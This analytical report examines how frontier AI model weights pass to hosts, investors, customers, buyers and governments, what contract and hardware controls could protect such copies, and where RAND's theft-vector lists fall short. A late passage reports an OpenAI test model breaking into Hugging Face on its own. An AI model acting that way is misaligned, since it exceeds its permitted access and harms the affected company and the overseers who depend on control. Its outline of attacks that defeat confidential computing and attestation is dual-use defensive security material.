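The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 partly to stop relying on contractors' word. Its second phase would have required many contractors to pass an independent assessment from November 10, 2026. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon suspended that phase in July after research suggested it would drive many businesses out of defense work, and mentions an estimated cost to small businesses of over $7 billion. A task force had 60 days to recommend changes. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) still described the phase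 as suspended at the end of August.

Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, as Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, and Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, report. Many seem to be preparing for outside assessment anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a company in the certification business, had reached the second of CMMC's three levels or were still working towards it. But two other surveys in August found contractors growing more confident that they comply without being able to prove it, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*.

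This evidence suggests that a flow-down clause without outside checks is weak, even when the customer is the US government and false claims can lead to fraud cases. Weight hosting should still be easier to police than defense manufacturing, because the Pentagon has tens of thousands of suppliers, many of them small, while a frontier developer may have only a few hosts, all with large security teams.

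### What developers have promised about other companies' machines

The frameworks that frontier developers publish for managing catastrophic risks usually include security promises but contain little about outside hosts. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 was the most explicit of the three largest developers' frameworks. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the necessary security standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". This placed no duty on Amazon or Google, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

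OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes security controls for the company's more capable models but appears to contain no separate commitment about Microsoft or any other host. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also appears to have no terms for outside hosts, but it ties its recommended protections to RAND's security levels. Those levels include rules for suppliers, so Google may have accepted some duties about third parties by reference.

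The frameworks are also vague in general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept their promises. The scores cover only what the frameworks promise, and a developer's private contracts could have stricter terms.

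California's law on frontier AI gives the frameworks some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer's framework must cover how it secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A host could count as an external party, but the duty stays with the developer. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

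The EU's code of practice is more specific. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code as voluntary but says it demands extensive cybersecurity measures. Signatories commit to adequate protection for their models and the physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. For weights that aren't public, the code's annex calls for a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption in storage and transit, and confidential computing where appropriate. A complete register must include hosts' machines, so a developer needs contracts that require its hosts to report where the copies are. The code doesn't supply those terms or bind the hosts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed it as developers of their own models, but that doesn't make them responsible for Anthropic's.

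The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 comes closest to applying the Pentagon's approach to model weights. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to write that framework into procurement rules. The definition of covered AI includes model weights, and the framework is supposed to build on existing programs such as CMMC. No implementing rule appears to be public, and the Pentagon is still deciding what CMMC should look like. A finished rule would probably protect copies made for the Pentagon, such as Claude Gov, but not the developer's commercial copies.

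### RAND's supplier rules and the SL5 draft

RAND's security levels contain more terms that a contract could use than the developers' frameworks do. At SL2, the developer's security team reviews every new supplier, and suppliers' standards must comply with the developer's requirements. At SL3, any supplier that could reach sensitive material must be "validated to achieve security commensurate with that of the organization". SL3 also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 and, eventually, those in CMMC Level 3. RAND called for these measures without asking for certification, so the Pentagon's suspension doesn't remove them from SL3.

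One strict SL3 rule is that "no third-party service has access to the weights." Read literally, it would rule out Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon runs Anthropic's models for its own customers. But RAND clearly didn't mean to ban cloud storage at SL3, because the same level allows it on a cloud network reserved for sensitive data and on machines that no other organization uses. The two rules are compatible if the host can store the weights but none of its services can read them. RAND suspected that standard cloud service would not be enough at SL4, though a custom arrangement might be. A developer at that level would need at least a separate room for its hardware and should also vet its investors.

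The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*), is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard that developers could adopt by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), adds to NIST SP 800-53, a larger federal catalog of security controls, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. It would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each housed in a single building and without any outside network connection. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances could enter the surrounding area without an escort. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, would need an escort with that clearance, and at least two authorized people would have to be present at all times. These rules would apply to every facility on the protected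 network, so a cloud company's technicians might need an escort in their own building.

The draft includes a flow-down rule, under which the security controls in a prime contractor's contract are "also included in the contracts of subcontractors". It recommends that the developer look as far down as fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, assess all suppliers continuously, and consider foreign ownership or influence over them. It lists as an open question whether a developer's own security chief can credibly certify a facility that the government would otherwise inspect. The Pentagon's experience makes this question important.

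Neither RAND's levels nor the draft contains a model clause for a company that holds another company's weights. Their supplier rules fit hosts fairly well, because a host sells a service to the developer, but they fit investors and customers badly. An investor with a license isn't supplying anything that the developer could inspect before buying, and a customer with an installed copy is paying the developer. RAND's vetting of investors concerns their influence over the developer more than the security of a copy they might receive. A developer therefore has to write the security duties of investors and customers into the license or sales contract.

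### Terms for a weight-hosting contract

In its guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends that contracts include security requirements and divide responsibility clearly, and that suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them. *G.3 Manage suppliers*, part of the P-SSCRM framework for managing software suppliers, extends security terms to AI models and calls for vendors to monitor for leaked information and notify the customer. The table adapts this general advice on suppliers to model weights.

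| Subject | What the host promises | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and staff | To keep an agreed number of copies in listed buildings, and let only vetted, named staff work on those machines | Copies spread to sites and people the developer has never checked |
| Keys | To leave the keys under the developer's control and never export them | An administrator or intruder at the host decrypts the stored files |
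| Logging | To record every copy, decryption and administrator login in a log its staff cannot edit, and send it to the developer | An insider copies the weights unnoticed |
| Audit | To let the developer or an agreed auditor inspect sites, software and logs each year and after any incident | The host's security is worse than it claims |
| Breach notice | To alert the developer within an hour of any sign that weights have moved without approval, report fully within 72 hours, and preserve the evidence | The developer learns of a leak too late to limit it |
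| Legal demands | To tell the developer before complying unless the law forbids it, hand over no more than the order requires, and report a secret demand once free to do so | A government gets a copy before the developer can object |
| Onward transfer | To give the weights to nobody else, including affiliates and subcontractors, without written approval and the same terms | A recipient's employee or supplier passes the weights on |
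| Deletion | To destroy every copy and backup when the contract ends, list the devices that held them, and let the developer check | A forgotten copy outlives the contract |
| Change of control | To give 60 days' notice of a sale and let the developer remove the weights before it closes | A rival or foreign government gets a copy by buying the host |

Fast reporting matters more for model weights than in most defense contracts. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of files in about three and a half hours, or 20 times within the Pentagon's 72-hour reporting period. An alert within an hour might let the developer withdraw its keys or close a connection during the transfer. The host would send some false alarms, but these would do little harm compared with the loss of a model.

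Deletion is the hardest promise to verify, because nobody can prove that no other copy of a file exists. The best available evidence is the destruction of the encryption keys. If the weights were always encrypted outside the chips, and the only key was in hardware the developer controls, destroying that key makes every remaining encrypted copy useless. It doesn't affect a readable copy made earlier. The developer would need the host's logs to look for such a copy, so a contract should require the host to keep them well after the weights are deleted.

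The rule on onward transfer is a flow-down clause, and it can pass through several contracts. A cloud company may rent its building from a landlord, which hires a security firm, which uses temporary staff. Plexal and GCSCC (2026), a British innovation company and an Oxford research center, found that organizations deploying AI increasingly rely on services outside their direct control, including cloud infrastructure. Because the landlord never handles the files, it doesn't need every duty in the table, but it does need the rules on staff, visitor logs and breach notice.

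Other holders need different versions of these terms. An investor that wants to build its own products from the weights will need readable files, so the developer can't keep control of the keys and should insist on tighter limits on sites and staff. An air-gapped customer can't send logs to the developer continuously, but could let a cleared auditor read them on site. Most of these terms would be pointless once a company owns the weights through an acquisition, but they would still help during due diligence, when the sale might yet fail.

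### Where contracts fail

A contract can't override a lawful order. If a court orders a host to hand over the weights, the host's promise not to transfer them is no defense, and a secrecy order can delay the notice the host promised to give.

Weak bargaining power is a more common problem. The Pentagon can impose its clauses because it is an enormous customer, and the largest cloud companies built separate government clouds to win its business. Anthropic and OpenAI, which commit billions of dollars to hosts, can probably negotiate strict terms too. A startup renting a few hundred chips will usually have to accept the host's standard agreement, which may not let it inspect a building. Small developers would do better with a common set of terms that large hosts had already accepted, or a law that required hosts to offer them. Common terms would also make audits cheaper, since one auditor could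 check a site for several developers. But the auditing methods aren't ready. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh among the field's most important needs.

After a leak, even a well-drafted contract mostly provides money. Cloud companies commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees in their standard agreements. Suppose a startup spends $100 million training a model and $2 million a year hosting it. If the host's carelessness leaks the weights, the startup might recover 2% of its training costs. A higher limit would give the host a stronger reason to be careful, but no payment can retrieve the files, and the contract doesn't bind a stranger who downloads them. The damages also wouldn't normally cover harm to the public, for example if criminals used the model to attack hospitals.

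The contract is therefore most useful before anything goes wrong, because a host that expects audits and must produce logs is more likely to maintain its security. It protects reasonably well against carelessness at a reputable company, but poorly against an employee who wants to steal the weights or a government that wants a copy.

### Enforcing terms with hardware

Confidential computing can enforce a few of these terms without relying on the host to follow them. It depends on *attestation*, in which a chip proves what it is and what software it is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a digest of its firmware and software. The developer's key server sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the digest. The random number shows that the report is fresh, the signature shows that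 it came from a genuine chip, and the digest shows whether the software is an approved version. If all three checks pass, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, encrypted so that only the sealed part of that machine can read it.

Attestation directly enforces the clause on keys and much of the clause on onward transfer, since approved software won't export the files. It also helps with deletion, because the sealed copies become unreadable at the next restart if the developer stops sending keys. It is less useful for the clause on sites, because a signed report identifies a chip but not the building it is in. The developer could list which chips belong at which site, but someone could still move a server.

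RAND set three conditions for relying on confidential computing at SL4:

- The sealed environment resists physical attacks.
- It generates the key to the weights itself and never lets it out.
- It runs only audited, signed code, which can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

RAND noted in 2024 that AI chips did not meet the condition on physical attacks. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends partly on the server's main processor, and manufacturers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks. An attacker who controls the server might also run a series of approved operations that are harmless individually but together reveal the weights.

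*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains why confidential computing may not protect weights from someone with physical access to the hardware. Confidential computing encrypts data moving between protected chips and controls which programs may read a chip's memory, but it does not encrypt the weights in that memory. Someone who can probe the hardware or bypass its firmware may be able to read them. The protection also has to cover every machine involved, because one unprotected component defeats it. It slows responses by roughly 10–20%, and Jain and colleagues say most models run without it.

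Their own proposal is software that scatters and shuffles the weights in memory, so that a raw copy of the memory is hard to reassemble. It needs no new hardware and has little effect on speed, but they describe it as a way to make theft harder, not as a guarantee of secrecy. It fails against anyone who takes over the server's operating system or can read the map of where each piece is stored.

Attestation can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD processors. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report that makes an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers showed that the attack could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing.

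The attacker must be able to open the server, which most hackers can't do but the host can. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a curious administrator than against a host whose management has decided to take the weights. To guard against such a host, the developer still needs inspections, cameras and its own staff on site, which it can get only through the contract.

Limiting how much data can leave a site would work even if the sealed hardware failed. RAND suggests that at SL4 the hardware should limit all outgoing data per year to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights. For Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, that is 78 gigabytes a year, or about 2,500 bytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, a site could send out about 620 tokens per second, enough for 12 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. A developer could accept that limit for a backup or a small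 research site, but a cloud company serving the model to the public would have to divide the copies among a great many separately limited machines. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits for the same reason. Some called them incredibly useful, while others expected them to severely harm legitimate use.

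## Do lists of theft methods undercount these routes?

Gaps in RAND's list of 38 attack vectors could have led to gaps in its security levels, depending on how RAND chose the entries and how much of the missing routes the closest entries already cover.

### How the 2024 list came about

RAND limited its study in advance to the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of frontier models' weights, and to measures that developers can take themselves. It collected possible vectors from published sources and from interviews with 32 experts. To make the list, a vector had to help an attacker directly to reach the weights or remove them. It also needed one of these kinds of support:

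- evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world
- a majority view, among the experts who commented on it, that it was new but likely
- testimony from several experts that attackers had used it, even though the evidence was not public

RAND's final list has 38 vectors in nine categories. For example, seven vectors involve physical access, five involve human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or planting people), and three involve suppliers. For a few vectors, RAND had no direct evidence and gave a similar case instead.

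The experts then helped score each vector from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5. RAND defines a score as the chance that one attempt by one attacker succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. A 1 means a chance of up to 20%, a 3 means 40–60%, and a 5 means more than 80%. An attempt succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. As a rule, the defense against a vector belongs at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1.

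The choice of experts may have shaped the list. RAND interviewed 14 senior staff members from frontier AI companies, six national security officials, six security specialists from industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. None of these groups consists of lawyers or acquisition negotiators, who would know the most about licenses, sales and court orders.

### The entries closest to an authorized transfer

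Five of the 38 entries come closest to the routes by which weights leave a developer with its consent or under a legal order. The table gives their scores and the security level the rule would assign to a defense against each.

| Entry | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defense starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
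| Organizationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 |
| Organizational leverage attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

In an *organizational leverage attack*, an adversary gains financial or legal power over a developer, perhaps through an investment or grant that looks innocent, and uses it to get access. An investor might also propose a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. RAND's example is the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used legitimate business with US companies to steal trade secrets. The entry describes business relationships used as cover for an attack and leaves out investors that openly receive weights under a contract and then guard them badly.

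RAND's entry on *organizationally approved access* covers both consent and compulsion in two sentences and an example. Such access happens with the knowledge of some or all of the organization's leaders, and someone may pay the organization for it, often in secret. The example is Carnivore, which the FBI used in the late 1990s and early 2000s to monitor internet traffic with a court's authorization. It doesn't fit the description well, because a company that accepts secret payments has chosen to cooperate, while an internet provider that receives a court order has little choice.

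The entry on *vendors* covers suppliers that can reach the developer's data, such as a code-hosting service. In both of its examples, outsiders exploited the supplier. One group hacked the US government's personnel office with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The entry on *additional copies* covers backups, files left over from training, and private copies that the security team has forgotten or never knew about. One example is a stolen laptop with personal data on 17.5 million US veterans and military personnel. These are copies that an organization has neglected, whereas a developer that sends weights to a customer knows that the copy exists.

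For *military takeover*, RAND cites Myanmar's 2021 coup, when soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. The low scores don't measure how likely a developer's own government is to demand its weights. When RAND analyzes states, it mostly assumes that a foreign country is trying to take the weights secretly. It warns that developers will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

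### The 2026 list for research methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list in 2026 to the theft of research methods and identified 44 vectors in the same nine categories. They used a stricter test than their predecessors. A vector had to:

1. directly help an attacker obtain or learn the methods
2. be feasible
3. require security measures distinct from those for other vectors
4. differ from the 2024 vectors or need some change to apply to research methods
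5. be something security professionals can clearly tell apart from the rest

Their table keeps the entries on leverage attacks, vendors, additional copies and military takeover, but not organizationally approved access. They don't explain the omission there. They may have merged the entry with leverage attacks, or decided that professionals could not easily tell the two apart. The table also drops password guessing and model distillation. The practical effect is small, because the new security levels include the measures from the corresponding 2024 levels.

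The new list adds risks from former employees, which the experts thought even amateurs could exploit. This addition is more useful for understanding authorized transfers than the entry that was dropped. A former employee still knows what they learned after their permission to know it ends, and a customer that keeps a copy of the weights after its contract expires creates the same problem. But neither list has an entry for former customers or licensees.

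Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define "without authorization" by the transfer, not by anyone's credentials, so a list of theft methods based on their definition could include some authorized recipients of weights. The definition covers the customer's employee who leaked miqu. It would also cover a host that is allowed to run a model but copies it for its own research. It doesn't cover a company that buys the developer, however poor the buyer's security is.

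### The argument that the lists undercount

The argument goes as follows:

1. Licenses, hosting contracts, installations, sales and legal orders can put usable copies of frontier weights in other hands.
2. Lists of theft methods have few entries for these routes.
3. These copies need different defenses from those that stop thieves.
4. Developers and governments base security requirements on the lists.
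5. The requirements therefore leave out defenses that these copies need.

There is good evidence that the lists influence requirements. Stelling and colleagues quote a developer's framework that bases its planned security measures on RAND's recommendations. The quoted measures would strengthen protection of weights and code and restrict who can reach the training systems. Both protect the developer's own systems, and their stated purpose is to make the weights extremely difficult to steal. Google DeepMind's framework also refers to RAND's levels.

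The 2024 report also shows this influence. Leverage attacks first score above 1 for OC4 attackers, and investor vetting first appears at SL4. But RAND didn't apply its rule mechanically. Additional copies already score 2 for amateurs, which would put the defense at SL1, yet monitoring copies across the developer's network appears at SL2. The experts also suggested measures that don't depend on any one vector. An omission from the list therefore makes a gap in the requirements more likely but doesn't prove one exists.

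The table shows whether each route meets the main criteria from both lists. Where there is no direct evidence, a similar case is enough, as it was for RAND.

| Route | Known misuse or leak | Does the recipient get a usable copy? | Defenses specific to the route | Closest entry in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated release to researchers or early customers | LLaMA and miqu | Yes | Fewer recipients, a fingerprint in each copy | None | Missing |
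| Investor's license | None public | Yes, once the developer delivers it | License terms, change-of-control clauses | Leverage attacks | Partly covered |
| Cloud hosting | None public for weights, but many breaches of suppliers | Yes, unless sealed hardware prevents it | Few, since supplier rules mostly fit | Vendors | Mostly covered |
| Copy installed for a customer | None public | Yes, unless encryption prevents it | On-site audits, agreed deletion | Additional copies | Partly covered |
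| Sale of the developer or its weights | None public for weights; the purchase of Crypto AG is similar | Yes | Clean teams, conditions on the buyer | Leverage attacks | Missing |
| Government order to the developer | None public | Yes, if the order demands one | A court challenge before delivery | Approved access, military takeover | Partly covered |
| Legal demand to a host | None public for weights; Carnivore is similar | Only if the host can decrypt the files | Keys held by the developer, notice clauses | Approved access | Partly covered |
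| Inspection by a regulator or evaluator | None public | Normally not | Temporary accounts, supervised rooms | Vendors | Doesn't qualify |
| Court discovery | None public for frontier weights | Normally not | Protective orders | Approved access | Doesn't qualify yet |

The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and through it gained access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades. RAND used the case as an example of backdoors and supply chain attacks. It is also an example of spies getting secrets by buying a company, and a hostile buyer could do the same to an AI developer.

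Only the gated release qualifies on direct evidence. Several other routes have given weights to new recipients, but no public case shows anyone misusing the weights after the transfer. Inspection and discovery don't qualify because the recipients normally don't get a copy.

Treating any of these routes as an attack vector is also a problem. When OpenAI gives weights to Microsoft under a contract, nobody is attacking OpenAI, so the transfer fails the first test on both lists. An attack would begin only if someone at Microsoft passed the weights to an outsider, or if Microsoft used them in ways the contract forbids. The same is true of a researcher, a host, a customer or a prospective buyer. The list is therefore missing one method, *onward disclosure by an authorized recipient*, which applies to all of them.

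Government orders and demands to hosts use a different method, *compelled disclosure*. RAND partly covered it with the Carnivore example but described it as a form of cooperation. It would make more sense as a separate entry because the defenses differ. A developer can prevent its executives from secretly selling access by giving its security team the power to refuse, which is close to what RAND recommends at SL4. That power is useless against a valid court order, where the developer needs a quick legal challenge and keys that only it holds.

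These two additions would bring the list to 40 entries. That is a much smaller correction than adding all nine routes.

Onward disclosure could also change the level at which some defenses begin. The LLaMA leaker needed little more than an approved application and a torrent program, so for a loosely controlled release the method would probably score above 1 even for amateurs, which would place its defenses at SL1. An employee of a closed developer's business partner is more like an insider, and RAND puts insiders in OC3, which would place the defenses at SL3. Investor vetting doesn't start until SL4, so a developer at SL3 might send weights to an unvetted investor, although the rules on centralized storage might prevent the transfer anyway.

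### Replies in defense of the lists

Defenders of the 2024 list can argue that the number of entries on a subject doesn't measure its importance. RAND sorted the vectors into categories mainly for readability. Physical access has seven entries and social engineering (tricking employees into helping) has one. Yet social engineering scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for OC3, while six of the seven physical methods score 1 for amateurs. Splitting one entry into three would lengthen the list without improving security. The total still attracts attention. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, for example, has a heading about "approximately 40 attack vectors".

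This reply is right about counting, so "undercount" is a slightly misleading word for the problem. But it doesn't justify leaving a method out, because an unlisted method gets no score, and the rule then assigns no defense to it.

Another reply is that a lawful transfer isn't theft. RAND said it was studying theft, and called its vectors illustrative, "not exhaustive". It would be unfair to fault a list of ways to steal weights for omitting SpaceX's purchase of xAI, because the owners agreed to the deal.

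The reply works less well for onward disclosure. RAND's introduction mentions two irreversible leaks, miqu and LLaMA. Neither appears among the real-world examples for the 38 vectors, although they were the best available evidence that weights get out. The 2026 definition of "without authorization" would cover both if the recipients had no permission to publish, which is clear for miqu and very likely for LLaMA. Adding onward disclosure would therefore fit the purpose of both lists.

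Defenders can also point out that several entries already deal with partners. Besides the entries in the table of scores, RAND has one on the services and equipment a developer uses. Its examples include attacks on Microsoft's Azure cloud and a breach of the login management company Okta that gave hackers access to 366 other companies. The security levels also cover models that a separate organization runs on its own premises. RAND also warns that some people, for example in a legal department or law enforcement, may have emergency "break glass" access to all the encryption keys. An attacker who took over such an account could bypass most other defenses.

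This argument is convincing for cloud hosts, which are suppliers in the ordinary sense, but less so for investors and customers, because the supplier rules don't fit their contracts. Measures such as monitoring copies across the developer's network also stop working once the files are on someone else's.

Some defenses against theft also protect these copies. Encryption, access logs and sealed hardware hinder dishonest partners as well as thieves. Gekker and colleagues discuss a secure module that would use hardware to enforce custody of the weights. It could allow deployment at sites where today's confidential computing isn't secure enough, such as highly sensitive national security facilities. It could also let countries verify each other's promises about where a model runs and who can use it. If such a module worked, a customer could run a model without being able to copy it, and the developer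 would need to rely much less on the customer's employees.

The module wouldn't help against a buyer that acquires the developer, because the buyer would control the module too. It also wouldn't help if a court could order the developer to unlock it. Sales and legal orders therefore most clearly need different defenses. For hosting and installed copies, the developer mostly needs to extend familiar defenses to machines it doesn't own, and to get the holder to agree to them in a contract.

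### The record of confirmed losses

At first sight, the public record suggests that authorized recipients are a bigger danger than thieves. LLaMA and miqu leaked through such recipients. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft, and none seems to have emerged in the year since.

In September 2026, US agencies accused six companies based in China of extracting capabilities from US models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). The accusation apparently concerns distillation rather than copying the weight files. RAND counts distillation as an attack vector because its definition of the problem includes mimicry. It gave the method a score of only 2 for OC3 and OC4 attackers, but noted that the nature of the attack could change very rapidly. If the agencies are right, those scores are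 probably too low now.

In the other incident, in July, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). There appears to be no confirmation that it took anyone's weights. Still, the case suggests that the 2024 list may be incomplete in other ways too, since its attacker classes describe people and organizations, not a model acting alone.

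The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A spy agency that steals weights has reason to stay quiet because it wants to keep using them, whereas the people who leaked LLaMA and miqu posted them on a public message board.

Suppose each theft by a state has a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. If there had been ten such thefts, the chance that we would have heard of none would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows that ten secret thefts would be compatible with what we know. An authorized recipient could also have sold a copy in secret, so the number of leaks may be too low as well.

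The leaked models are also a poor basis for comparison, since few attackers would steal weights they could apply for. So the record shows that authorized recipients do leak weights, which is enough to justify an entry on the list, but we can't use it to determine whether such leaks are more common than successful thefts.

### The arithmetic of extra holders

Suppose that *n* holders of the weights each have a chance *p* of losing their copy in a given year. If the holders are independent, the chance of at least one loss is:

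1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses a hypothetical *p* of 1% a year.

| Holders | Chance of a loss within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 14% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 39% |
| 30 | 26% | 78% |

A small risk per holder becomes serious when many holders keep copies for years. The number of holders has been rising. In 2023 OpenAI named Microsoft as the only outside recipient of its private weights, but Amazon and Los Alamos have since received copies of some models, and Google probably has too.

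The feasibility scores can't give a realistic value for *p* because they estimate how likely one attempt is to bring an attacker closer to the weights at a company with basic security. The chance that a well-defended host loses the weights in a year depends on how many attackers try and whether any complete all the steps.

Independence is also a poor assumption, because holders often share weaknesses. They may use the same chips, the same software or, like Okta's customers, the same login company. If the only danger to 30 holders is one shared flaw with a 1% chance of exposing them all, the chance of a loss is 1%, not 26%. At the other extreme, if no two holders lose their copies in the same year, the chance is 30 × 1%, or 30%. With a 1% risk for each holder, the true figure must be between 1% and 30%, and shared weaknesses move it towards the lower end. However, a flaw at a large cloud company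 could expose several developers' models together.

Holders also differ in how secure they are. If nine careful holders each have a 0.1% risk of losing the weights and one careless holder has a 10% risk, the average risk is close to 1% and the chance of at least one loss is about 10.8%. Removing the careless holder cuts that chance to 0.9%, while removing a careful one barely changes it. A developer should therefore spend more effort on finding its least secure holder than on reducing the number of holders.

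Attackers will look for the weakest recipient too. If a developer makes one host much more secure, an attacker may turn to another, so the second host's risk rises even though nothing about it has changed. The formula can't represent this because it treats each holder's risk as fixed.

### Measuring a transfer that is certain to happen

The formula is even less suitable for lawful transfers themselves. When OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos, the chance that someone else would get the weights was 100%, because that was the purpose of the delivery. If we counted this as a loss, the formula would return 100% however many other holders there were, and it would give the same result for a copy in a guarded nuclear laboratory as for a torrent on 4chan.

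It is more useful to separate the delivery from what happens afterwards:

added risk = chance of delivery × chance that the recipient then loses or misuses the copy

Suppose a developer is certain to install a copy at a laboratory that has a 0.5% chance of losing it each year. The added risk is 0.5% a year. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a court will order the developer this year to give a copy to an opponent's expert, who would have a 5% chance of losing it. The added risk from the order is only 0.1%, even though the expert is ten times as likely as the laboratory to lose a copy. These numbers are also invented, but the example shows why a routine delivery to a careful customer may deserve more attention than an alarming but unlikely court order.

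The risk also depends on how long the recipient keeps the copy. At a steady risk of 1% a year, a copy deleted after 30 days adds a risk of about 0.08%. If the recipient keeps it for five years, the risk is 4.9%, about 60 times as high. An agreed deletion date can therefore reduce the risk more than many technical measures, as long as the recipient does delete the copy.

Misuse is harder to quantify than loss. If a government orders a developer to hand over weights so that it can remove the model's refusals, the government will almost certainly remove them. The developer may consider that misuse, while officials consider it the lawful purpose of the order. Better security at the government's data center would protect the copy from thieves, but it wouldn't settle whether the government should have it.
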